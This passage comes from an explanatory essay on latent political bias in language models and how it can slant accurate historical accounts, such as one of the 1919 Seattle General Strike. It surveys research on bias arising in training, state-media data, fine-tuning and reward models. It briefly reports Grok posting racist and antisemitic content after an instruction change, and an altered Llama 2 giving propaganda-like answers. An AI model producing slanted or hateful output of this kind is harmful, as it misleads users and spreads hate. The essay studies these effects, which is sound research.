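# Latent ideological bias in language models and the framing of historical accounts

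## What it means for a model to slant an accurate account

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, is a program that has learned to write by training on a very large collection of text. Latent ideological bias is a model's tendency, learned in training, to favour one political reading of a subject without being told to. An account of a historical event can be accurate and still show this bias through which facts the model includes, whom it names as the actor and which words it picks. The slant of a particular text is its political direction.

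Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "What was the Seattle General Strike?" and wants about 500 words. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) gives the bare outline: 65,000 workers stopped work from 6 to 11 February 1919, in the first "general" strike in the United States. A fuller account could add that shipyard workers had walked out in January over pay, and other unions joined them in sympathy. Strikers ran kitchens and delivered milk. The mayor, Ole Hanson, brought in extra police and threatened martial law. The shipyard workers did not get their raise, and much of the national press treated the strike as a rehearsal for revolution.

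A model can slant an account without writing a false sentence, by choosing how much space to give each part. If a 500-word account, about twenty-five sentences long, has eight sentences on the kitchens and one on Hanson, the reader gets a story about workers who kept a city fed. With eight sentences on Hanson and the alarm in the press, it becomes a story about a city that faced down an uprising.

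Even a much longer account would have to leave things out. *Philosophy of History and Historiography*, by Kuukkanen, recounts the philosopher Carl Hempel's point that a complete description of a single event would have to state every property of everything in the region for as long as the event lasted. No historian attempts that. Historians also have to select causes. In an example from the historian E. H. Carr, which Kuukkanen retells, a drunk driver runs over a man who had gone out to buy cigarettes. The drink, the faulty brakes, the blind corner and the cigarettes may all have contributed to the death, but Carr kept only the causes that apply to other cases. A writer's choice of causes depends on the question the writer is trying to answer. Wartime wage controls, union radicals and stubborn employers are all candidates for Seattle, and a short answer will probably lead with one of them.

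The choice matters because, as Shu and colleagues note, what people learn about history informs their attitudes and policy preferences. Someone who remembers the 1919 Seattle strike for the strikers feeding the city may be more patient with a transit strike today than someone who remembers it as an attempted takeover. Many people now ask chatbots such questions. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use a chatbot, and roughly a quarter of all adults do so daily. Four in ten use chatbots to get information and six in ten read AI summaries in search results, according to Search Engine Journal's coverage of the same survey. These figures cover all kinds of information, so the share who ask about history is surely smaller.

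### Framing, and what it is not

The two Seattle stories differ in framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. Writers can make a point more salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a symbol the audience already knows. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War, in which journalists treated certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheist aggressors and recommended US support for the other side. Many sentences do none of these things, but one sentence can do several.

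An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman describes, shows how much framing can affect people's choices when the facts stay the same. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72 percent chose the first. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time, 22 percent chose the first. Both descriptions were accurate. Historical summaries are rarely so closely matched, since two accounts of a strike usually differ in content as well as wording.

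Entman considered what a text omits as important as what it includes. Readers could supply a missing explanation themselves, but he thought most people know too little about most political matters to do so. He also thought a reporter could follow every rule of objective journalism and include some opposing facts, yet still let one interpretation dominate the story. However, a frame that a researcher finds in a text may not influence its readers, because its salience to them depends partly on what they already believe. The slant of an account and its effect on opinion therefore need separate evidence.

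Framing is easy to confuse with other chatbot faults. A model that wrongly dates the strike to March has made a factual error. One that quotes a speech Hanson never gave has invented something, which engineers often call hallucination. One that declines to discuss the strike because the topic is political has refused. Any of these faults can also have a political direction, but a reader can catch the first two with a good reference book and the third is obvious, whereas a framed account can pass all such checks.

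Omission alone does not make a text slanted either. Jan Burzlaff, a historian of Nazi Germany at Cornell, asked ChatGPT to summarise the experiences of Holocaust survivors. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* reports that ChatGPT left out a moment from the testimony of Luisa D., who was seven, when her mother cut a finger and fed the blood to her dying child. This is a serious loss for anyone who wants to understand what happened to her, but it becomes slant only if the omissions tend to favour one political reading over another.

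### White's plots, and the replies

Entman was writing about news. In *Metahistory* (1973), the theorist Hayden White had made a related but broader argument about historians. According to Maza's *Facts or Fictions?*, White held that evidence about the past does not come in the form of a story. A list of events by date would mean little to a modern reader, so historians give the facts a plot, mostly without deciding to. Western historians draw on four plots: romance, comedy, tragedy and satire. E. P. Thompson told the British Industrial Revolution as a tragedy, with artisans doomed to exploitation and poverty. Another historian could tell it as a comedy, in which the setbacks end in reconciliation because everyone's standard of living rises.

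According to *Stories About History* (2002), choosing a plot imposes an ending and a test of which facts are relevant. A romance about Seattle has to include the kitchens, while a comedy has to include the return to work and perhaps some later settlement between the unions and the employers.

White called historical narratives "verbal fictions, the contents of which are as much invented as found", a line that *Narrative Truth* notes caused a good deal of controversy. He denied that this meant historians make things up. By Maza's account, he accepted that facts exist and thought readers could tell good history from bad by its research, logic and use of evidence. He disputed the idea that the facts determine the story.

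Many historians still thought White made too little of how facts limit what they can say. Ankersmit (1998), in *Hayden White's Appeal to the Historians*, granted that the complaint had some basis but defended White, arguing that historians themselves too easily assume their accounts are true. According to Kuukkanen, the philosopher Chris Lorenz objected on different grounds, arguing that narratives refer to a real past and carry knowledge of it, so historians can judge them by scope, explanatory power and comprehensiveness. Kuukkanen makes the more modest claim that such standards rarely pick out one correct account, but do show that some are more defensible than others and that some are untenable. White himself later softened his position. The York Historian's *Hayden White* (2017) describes an essay in which he suggested that certain events do not fit certain plots. A historian could try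 to write the Third Reich as a comedy, but the attempt would fail because of the events themselves.

These positions are closer than they seem. White's argument implies that no instruction will get a model to write 500 words of connected history without a frame, but readers can still compare two framed accounts and find one better supported, as his critics' argument implies. For example, an account of Seattle that never mentions the shipyard workers' pay is worse than one that does, whatever the reader's politics.

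### Where a model's habits come from

A model's framing of history comes from its training, much as a historian's comes from their life. That training happens in stages. In pre-training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, adjusting it each time to improve its predictions. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives in the manner of the texts it learned from, so it might follow a question about Seattle with an essay or with more exam questions.

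Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on example answers, and then on judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better. If the judges tend to prefer one way of talking about labour disputes, the model can learn it, even when nobody involved was thinking about politics.

After training, a developer can still steer a model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user usually does not see. It may set a tone, assign a role or rule out certain topics. Changing the prompt does not change the trained model. In discussing latent bias, Shu and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok as an example of developers guiding a model on purpose. Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change in its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. But if latent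 bias means bias produced by training, a change of instructions is a different cause and needs a different remedy.

### Three requests that people run together

Slanted history from a chatbot can begin with any of three quite different requests:

- "Write a 500-word summary of the Seattle General Strike of 1919."
- "You are a conservative who distrusts unions. Write a 500-word summary of the Seattle General Strike of 1919."
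- "Write a 500-word summary of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 that will convince readers that general strikes are wrong."

The first prompt asks for a default account and gives no viewpoint, so the user did not ask for any slant in the answer and may not notice it. The second gives the model a viewpoint, and any slant that results is prompted framing. The third, persuasive prompting, asks the model to persuade the reader, which gives it a reason to anticipate objections, choose the most moving example and drop whatever weakens the case. A model given only a viewpoint might do some of this, or it might write a fairly restrained summary with a few adjectives that reveal the viewpoint.

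Shu and colleagues use the term "prompting bias" for text of both the second and third kinds. This works well enough for separating latent bias from everything a user asks for, but it causes problems when someone applies a result about persuasive text to ordinary questions. Even if text written to change minds succeeds, we learn little about what happens to a student who asks a model for help with homework.

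A model's own slant is not always easy to separate from the user's. A user who asks "Why did radicals try to take over Seattle in 1919?" implies a viewpoint without stating it, and a model that answers in the same terms is partly following the user. A fair test of default accounts therefore needs questions as neutral as the first prompt above.

### "Latent" is a claim about cause

Calling a lean latent attributes it to the model's training, which can be wrong even when the default account does lean to the left or the right. The lean may come from the system prompt instead. If it disappears when a researcher removes or rewrites those instructions, training was not the main cause. The lean may also come from the user's wording. If so, reversing the slant of the wording should reverse the lean. A chatbot that searches the web may be repeating the slant of the pages it found. Because models vary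 their answers from one run to the next, a lean in a single answer may also be due to chance, in which case it should average out over many runs.

Shu and colleagues tested whether the liberal framing in their default summaries came from the role they had assigned the model. They had told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to act as a historian and teacher, and it could have learned that history teachers write in a certain way. The framing remained when they used a simpler system message without the role. This makes training a more likely source, but doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it, or training two copies on different material, would test the effect of training more directly.

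Calling a bias "latent" also doesn't imply that anyone intended it. Shu and colleagues say that biases can enter at several stages of training, some by accident and some because developers wanted a certain perspective. Either kind could produce the same text.

### No text is the zero point

Any measurement of slant needs a baseline. Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia, a sensible choice because it is free, familiar and written by many people. But if a model's account of the strike favors the strikers more than the Wikipedia article does, the comparison alone cannot show whether the model leans left of a fair account, Wikipedia leans right of one, or both lean left, the model more so.

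Entman saw the same difficulty in opinion polling. He imagined three ways of framing an issue that win 40, 50 and 60 percent approval. To find out which figure is the public's real opinion, citizens and leaders would first have to agree which frame was the most accurate, fair and complete, and he thought the attempt looked futile. People who disagree about strikes will disagree about what counts as a fair summary of a strike, for much the same reasons.

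Agreement among experts is better evidence than one person's sense of balance, though it has misled people before. Maza recalls that American historians around 1900 believed they could simply collect the facts and arrange them "as the facts themselves demanded", in the words of one of them, Edward Potts Cheyney. She argues that this ideal was easy to hold partly because the leading departments consisted almost entirely of white Protestant men from comfortable families, and nobody was there to challenge it plausibly. Their view seemed neutral partly because they all shared it. Encyclopedia writers can share an outlook too, as can the people who rate a chatbot's answers.

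The midpoint between the parties' positions is not a neutral baseline either, because it moves whenever one of them changes position. When one side's account fits the evidence badly, moving halfway toward it also makes a summary less accurate. For the same reason, slant is not always a defect, since a summary can be to the left or right of Wikipedia because it has better evidence.

Researchers can still measure slant if they state the standard they are using. A second team can check whether an account is kinder to the strikers than the Wikipedia article of the same length, or whether specified raters place it further left on a specified five-point scale, but it can't check a claim that the account is "biased" if no standard is given.

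## How training gives a model its biases

Examining a model's training data is the most direct way to find the source of its bias, but researchers can do this for only a few models because most developers keep that data private. For the rest, they have to compare versions of a model or train one further themselves.

If most texts about general strikes describe them sympathetically, pre-training makes a base model more likely to use sympathetic words. But if the prompt is the opening lines of an alarmed article from a 1919 business newspaper, the model will probably continue in that tone. Because a base model can write in many voices, the balance of its training text should matter most when the prompt gives little clue about which voice to use, as with a plain request for a 500-word summary.

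### The politics of the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues counted the political documents in the public training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because their training collections do not overlap, so any political lean the collections share cannot come from documents they have in common.

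The largest collection, Dolma 3, is about four terabytes, which is too much to classify in full. The team drew random samples, aiming for 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the others, and excluded code, mathematics and anything not in English. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and when they disagreed, the same model's label was always used. "Neutral" covered recipes and football reports as well as political writing with no evident lean.

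| Training text | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
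| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

All six collections contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text. About 2.5 percent of post-training documents are political, compared with 5.4 percent in pre-training, but the imbalance among them is much greater. Left-leaning and right-leaning documents both cover the federal government, climate and China, but the left-leaning ones give more space to minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones to taxation, gun laws and Christianity. A model could therefore learn from the imbalance which subjects usually come up, as well as which positions people take on them.

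The classifier misses left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. On 2,923 human-rated news articles, it identified 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. On a smaller set of documents from the training data itself, it identified 89 and 81 percent, respectively. If the news figures held for Dolma 3, the true left-to-right ratio would be about 2.25 rather than 1.77. That correction ignores neutral documents wrongly labeled political. About 94 percent of the Dolma 3 sample was labeled neutral, so even a low rate of such errors could move the ratio in either direction. A cruder check that doesn't use the classifier gives some reassurance. Ceron and colleagues counted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet and found an imbalance in the same direction in the three pre-training collections that record web addresses.

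The team had another model label documents as supporting or opposing a position on each of eight issues, such as a larger welfare state, stricter migration rules or tougher policing, because knowing that a document leans left does not show which policies it favours. The stance score for an issue is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the score is (300 − 100) / 400, or +0.5. Scores range from −1, if every document that takes a side is opposed, to +1, if every one is in favour.

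They scored the models on a similar scale, using 239 statements from websites that help Europeans decide how to vote, for example that childcare should be free at least three days a week. Models often change their answer when the wording changes, so the researchers tested each statement in six versions, including negated ones, and with twelve different instructions. They ran each combination thirty times, for 2,160 answers per statement. A model that consistently agrees with a statement across these variations scores near +1, and one whose answers vary scores near 0.

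The team then correlated each model's eight scores with the eight scores of its training data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean that they have no such relation. The average across seven pairings of a model with its data was 0.88. The highest correlation, 0.96, was for OLMo 3 after training on example answers. Its base model was already at 0.91 or 0.92, which Ceron and colleagues take as a sign that pre-training had largely set the pattern.

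The average correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it appears. Each correlation is based on eight points, and for Falcon 2 the plausible range runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, the correlation was 0.66 and the range includes zero. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of OLMo 3, so they are far from independent. Correlation also doesn't show whether a model's bias is as strong as that of its training text. A model whose scores were all half those of its training text would still have a correlation of 1.

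The larger problem is that the four pre-training collections barely differ in their stances, which correlate at 0.96 on average. Falcon 2's answers would therefore probably match Pythia's training text about as well as its own. To show that models follow their data, researchers would want a collection that leans the other way and a model trained on it, and this study has neither. Ceron and colleagues say that the link does not prove cause.

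### State media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a study of news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They first looked for this news in CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use for pre-training. By matching runs of five words, they found that 1.64 percent of Chinese-language documents, or 3.1 million, overlapped with state-coordinated news, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

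Much of this text appears outside government websites. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrases spread through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like part of the general information environment. A developer who blocked the official outlets would still collect many copies that no longer carry the original outlet's name.

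To test whether commercial developers had filtered state media out of their training data, Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of phrases distinctive of state media. The models produced the second half 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from ordinary web pages. This suggests the models were trained on the material, though it doesn't show how much the material affected them.

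The team then gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, additional pre-training on state-scripted news. With as few as 6,400 documents, the altered model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80 percent of comparisons with the original, where 50 percent would mean no change. The prompts were in Chinese and covered Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. In an example from Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, both models were asked whether China is an autocracy. The original answered that it was, while the altered one answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

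Only part of that 80 percent comes from the scripting. The team also trained copies of the model on news that the state controls but does not script, and on ordinary text from CulturaX. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the project's website, reports that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, with scripted news having the largest effect. The difference between scripted news and ordinary web text is therefore a better estimate of what the scripting adds than the full 80 percent, though an imperfect one, because the ordinary text includes some recirculated state news. The researchers also caution in Good Authority that recently added documents influence a model more, so the same 6,400 documents might have had much less effect if scattered through the whole of pre-training.

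If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine annotators, who did not know which answer was which, picked the Chinese-language one as more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The team also tested 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country. Where the press is less free, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. A repeat with 38 countries on GPT-5.5 found the same pattern. The cross-country comparison is the weakest evidence on its own, because countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, but it agrees with the experiment, which provides the causal evidence.

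The Chinese figures may not be the worst case. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts the share of state media in Uyghur web text as high as 17.8 percent. Other Uyghur text is scarce, so a developer who removes the state media may not have enough left to teach a model the language. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, decided to filter Russian propaganda anyway. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian-language web text on them mostly carries the view that the state allows. Waight and colleagues found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots, but governments that censor newspapers for domestic reasons can still change a foreign company's model.

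### From base model to chatbot

In 2023, Feng and colleagues traced political bias in language models to the slant of their pre-training text, and many researchers have since assumed that bias comes from that text. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested that assumption for bias between countries. They used seven pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the chat model its developer had made from it. Four pairs came from China, two from the United States and one from France. All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card.

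Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios about a dispute between two countries, with blanks for the names. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A says it was a navigation error and B says it was deliberate. They filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries, asked the model which country had acted more justifiably, A or B, and recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They ran every pair in both orders, to cancel any tendency to choose the country that came first, and balanced which one was the aggressor.

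A model could still choose China for some reason unrelated to the merits, such as a quirk of the wording, so the researchers also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should name China as the more justified country and its opponent as the less justified one. Their coherence filter kept only scenarios in which the answers switched countries in this way in at least 70 percent of cases, counting all fourteen models in English, French and Chinese. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed, but when the researchers lowered the threshold to 50 percent, 75 passed and the effects kept their direction.

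The results come in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means the model is equally likely to choose China or its opponent, and positive numbers favour China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 as a base model to +2.91 as a chat model. To turn log-odds into ordinary odds, one raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to that power:

- Base model: *e*^−0.15 ≈ 0.86, so odds of 0.86 to 1, or about a 46 percent chance of choosing China.
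- Chat model: *e*^2.91 ≈ 18.4, so odds of about 18 to 1, or a 95 percent chance.

Bladon and Bent call this an "18×" shift in odds, but that figure compares the chat model with even odds. The full shift from the base model is 2.91 − (−0.15) = 3.06 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by *e*^3.06, or about 21. The correction makes little practical difference because the base model's −0.15 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

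Qwen is also by far the most extreme case. The three Western models moved against China by between 0.72 and 2.04. Among the Chinese models, Baichuan moved from −0.25 to +0.17 and Zhipu's GLM from −1.47 to −0.10, which leaves both close to neutral, while 01.AI's Yi moved slightly against China. In six of the seven families, the model moved towards its developer's side. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence, but a test that also uses the size of each change gives a statistically significant result (p = 0.032).

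Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models as near neutral. They exclude the seventh, GLM, because they suspect its "base" version had already been trained on example answers. "Near neutral" is a generous description, because the six ranged from −0.15 to −0.73, and −0.73 means odds of about two to one against China.

A base model's score is also hard to interpret. Since base models have not learned to answer questions, a forced choice between two letters may fail to reveal a bias that would appear in other writing. Mistral's base model put less than 0.1% of its probability on "A" or "B". Qwen's put nearly all of its probability on them, which makes it a fairer test, but an even split between the letters could mean that the model has no bias or that it has not connected the letters to the story. Bladon and Bent accept that they cannot rule out hidden biases in the base models. They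 also cannot say whether post-training in general creates a bias or makes an existing one detectable by their test, though they think the Qwen result favours the first explanation.

The chat models' scores also depend on the test format. When Bladon and Bent let the models explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it picked China about as often as the other country. Google's Gemma moved further from zero, from −1.01 to −4.65. If a sentence or two of reasoning can change a score that much, a forced choice is a poor guide to what the same model would write in a 500-word account of a war.

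Pre-training and post-training are not fully separate for Qwen 2.5. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), its developers used earlier chat models to filter the pre-training text and to write some of it. The base model could therefore have picked up some of the habits of a finished chatbot before its own post-training began.

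It is unclear whether Alibaba intended this outcome. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes rules requiring companies there to restrict politically sensitive content, so deliberate training is plausible. A preference between countries could also be a by-product of training for something else, such as politeness or caution, and Bladon and Bent's data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Researchers who compare how models from different countries describe political figures also have trouble separating possible causes, because, as *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out, a developer's region affects its data, languages and moderation rules at once.

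### Which part of post-training matters

Supervised fine-tuning is the part of post-training that uses example answers, and preference training is the part that uses comparisons between answers. Developers rarely release intermediate copies of their models, so for *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did the training themselves and tested the model at regular intervals.

The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an earlier ChatGPT model, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks and answers. They then asked the models 550 questions that call for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

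The training examples made a large difference. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca hardly made it more neutral, but raised its support for immigration by 0.15. WildChat's answers came from a model that tended to avoid taking sides, and the Llama model apparently learned to do the same.

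Preference training usually changed these stances less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express nearly the same values, which gives the model little signal to shift. In one exception, a method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Preference training could move a model much further when the team used pairs of answers they had built to differ clearly in values.

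In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built eleven training sets from 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. The sets ranged from all-Republican to all-Democratic answers in steps of ten percentage points, and three base models were trained on each. When one party supplied most of the answers, the models sided with that party more often than the training data did. For example, a set with 70 percent Democratic answers produced a model that sided with Democrats more than 70 percent of the time. On questions that the training had not covered, the models shifted in the same direction, but by less. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, but they still favored the party that had supplied most of the answers.

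This makes the lopsided political data in OLMo 3's post-training seem more important than one would expect from its small volume. About 86 percent of the political documents among the model's example answers lean left. The comparison is limited because Liu and colleagues trained only on opinion questions, while politics makes up under 3 percent of OLMo 3's examples.

They also tried to undo the leanings they had created. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set worked well. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, left the models close to where they had started. A strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to return to the middle. A balanced dataset therefore does not guarantee a balanced model, because the result depends on what the model learned before. When Liu and colleagues used their partisan models to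 teach smaller ones, the smaller models picked up the preferences even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

### Economics lessons that change other opinions

Businesses often fine-tune a finished model further on their own material. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) found that this can shift a model's political leanings on subjects the material never mentions.

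Researchers fine-tuned separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three sets of answers to 200 economics questions: one favouring free markets, one left-leaning and one balanced. A model from another company wrote the answers in a dry, academic tone, under instructions not to mention parties or politicians. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models about criminal justice, the environment, culture and other topics, and a model judge rated each answer's political lean on a scale from 0 to 1. The free-market training moved the average rating 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning training moved it 0.168 to the left. Ratings barely changed for questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

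The next tests used material closer to what a company might use. With only 62 questions on subjects such as pricing, revenue forecasts and investment portfolios, the free-market version moved the model 0.135 to the right and its counterpart moved it 0.131 to the left. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved it 0.152 to the left. Those answers tended to explain one employee's problem in terms of wider structures, and the model seems to have learned to do the same on other subjects.

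The training sets are innocuous in the sense that their subjects are ordinary and their answers factually defensible, but Graham and colleagues wrote most of them to take a side. The results therefore do not show that training on just any business documents will change a model's politics. However, the economics answers that were meant to be balanced also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Either those answers were less balanced than intended, or the original model was already to the left of them. It is difficult to say which without an agreed neutral point.

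The size of the effect depends on the measure used. Judges from three other model families gave nearly the same ratings as the first, so the result is not peculiar to one judge. But on an existing set of opinion survey questions, where positive scores are left-leaning, the model's score moved only from +0.05 to +0.01 after the free-market training and to +0.07 after the left-leaning training. Gemma 3, a smaller open model, moved 0.04 to the right after the free-market training and 0.09 to the left after the left-leaning training. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one.

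Graham and colleagues also compared training with prompting by putting five of the economics examples into the original model's instructions and asking it the same questions. This reproduced most of the shift on economics but usually much less of it on unrelated subjects, especially with the free-market examples. The broader change therefore came from the training, so it counts as latent bias.

Some of the changes affected how the model explained causes. When asked about Black people, the model with free-market training attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than to discrimination. Historians of the American labour movement also have to decide which causes to emphasise. If a school fine-tuned a chatbot to teach market economics, the chatbot might also explain the Seattle strike differently, though this study did not test historical accounts.

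### Reward models

In preference training, many developers collect human judgements of some answers, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and use it to score new answers. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model gives higher scores to left-leaning answers, the chatbot can become more left-leaning even if no person expressed that preference.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, scored pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements with several open reward models, and all of them favoured the left-leaning statements. They then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the explicitly political items they found in the training data. In 11 of 12 cases, the new models also favoured the left-leaning statements. The left-leaning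 statements in the test may have been accurate more often, or truthful text may share a style or subject matter with left-leaning text, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the survey answers of sixty groups of Americans and found that they best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. Neither group is known for left-wing views, so the result is hard to reconcile with a simple leftward lean. It may not conflict with the results of Fulay and colleagues, though, because the two studies compared different things. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two statements scored higher, while Elle turned the scores for all the possible answers to a question into a distribution and compared it with the spread of answers within a group. A reward model that scores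 every option about the same will match a group whose members disagree with each other, whatever their politics. Elle also found worse matches for people with more extreme ideologies, who presumably agree with each other more, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

Reward models are language models with extra training, so they may retain some of what they learned earlier. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Tests with longer word lists showed the same split, as Llama-based models tended to favour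 words about individual achievement and Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships. The team also found this difference between the pre-trained versions of Llama and Gemma.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data to see whether the difference would disappear. It shrank early in training and then levelled off. With around 100,000 human judgements, the gap between Llama and Gemma mostly closed, but a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained by a different method still had a large gap after more than 630,000. The study did not test party politics, and favouring achievement or relationships is not the same as leaning right or left. But the findings do mean that pre-training can affect a chatbot twice, through its own base model and through the base model of the reward model that scores its answers.

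### Pre-training or post-training?

Ceron and colleagues think the pattern is largely in place after pre-training, while Bladon and Bent say in their title that humans are responsible, not the data. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Ceron and colleagues measured stances on policies such as welfare and migration, while Bladon and Bent measured preferences between countries. English-language web text appears fairly consistent on policy, judging by how closely the four collections agree. It may be much less consistent about which of two countries was in the right, which would leave more for post-training to settle. A model could easily get its views on welfare from pre-training and its view of China from post-training.

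The two studies also found similar results for base models but interpreted them differently. Ceron and colleagues found that base models gave weak and inconsistent answers, with no significant stance on two of the eight issues for OLMo 3 and on four for Pythia. Bladon and Bent found that base models scored fairly close to zero. In both studies, mainly the post-trained models showed clear leans. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that earlier, mostly American research found post-trained models leaning further left than their base models. Ceron and colleagues treat a faint lean in the base model as the origin of a later lean in the same direction, while Bladon and Bent treat a faint lean as roughly none.

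*The One-Word Census* (2026), a study with no political content, suggests how both could be right. It tested how often models give the same one-word answer as other models. In a large version of OLMo, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose from 23 percent in the base model to 54 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The base model already ranked that common answer first among the likely candidates in 68 percent of categories, and fine-tuning did not raise that figure. The preference therefore existed before fine-tuning, which made the model give its top-ranked answer more often. Some of the increase also came from the model learning to answer the question at all.

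If political leans work the same way, pre-training determines which views are most available, and post-training makes a mild tendency more consistent. This would fit OLMo 3 on welfare and the environment quite well. It fits Qwen on China less well, because the base model was close to an even split and the chat model was far from one. The experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Graham and colleagues also show that post-training can move the same base model in opposite directions, so it can do more than amplify existing leans. Some developers deliberately use it to train for political neutrality. However, Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers by adding pre-training text alone. There is good evidence that either stage can produce a lean, but how much each contributes to a particular commercial chatbot is unknown, since outsiders can see neither its data nor its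 intermediate versions.

In these studies, models had to agree or disagree, choose a letter, answer questions about current politics or score a statement, and none of the studies measured historical prose. A model that reliably supports a larger welfare state may or may not write eight sentences about Seattle's strike kitchens. Pre-training probably affects historical accounts more than answers to opinion questions, because it also supplies the facts. If most of the model's training text about the strike came from labour historians, their choice of details would affect its summary even if post-training had made it perfectly even-handed about unions today.

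OLMo 3 would allow a direct test, because its developers publish the base model and the later versions along with the training data. A researcher could have every version write about the same events and compare each account with the same reference article. The base model would need an opening to continue, such as the first line of an encyclopedia entry, but that line would also lead it to imitate an encyclopedia's style.

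## How accurate text carries a slant, and how the slant is measured

A model that writes a historical account chooses facts, actors and words, as well as what to put first, what to give as the cause, whom to quote and how to sum up the event's meaning at the end. The account becomes slanted when most of these choices favour the same side.

### One strike, two accounts

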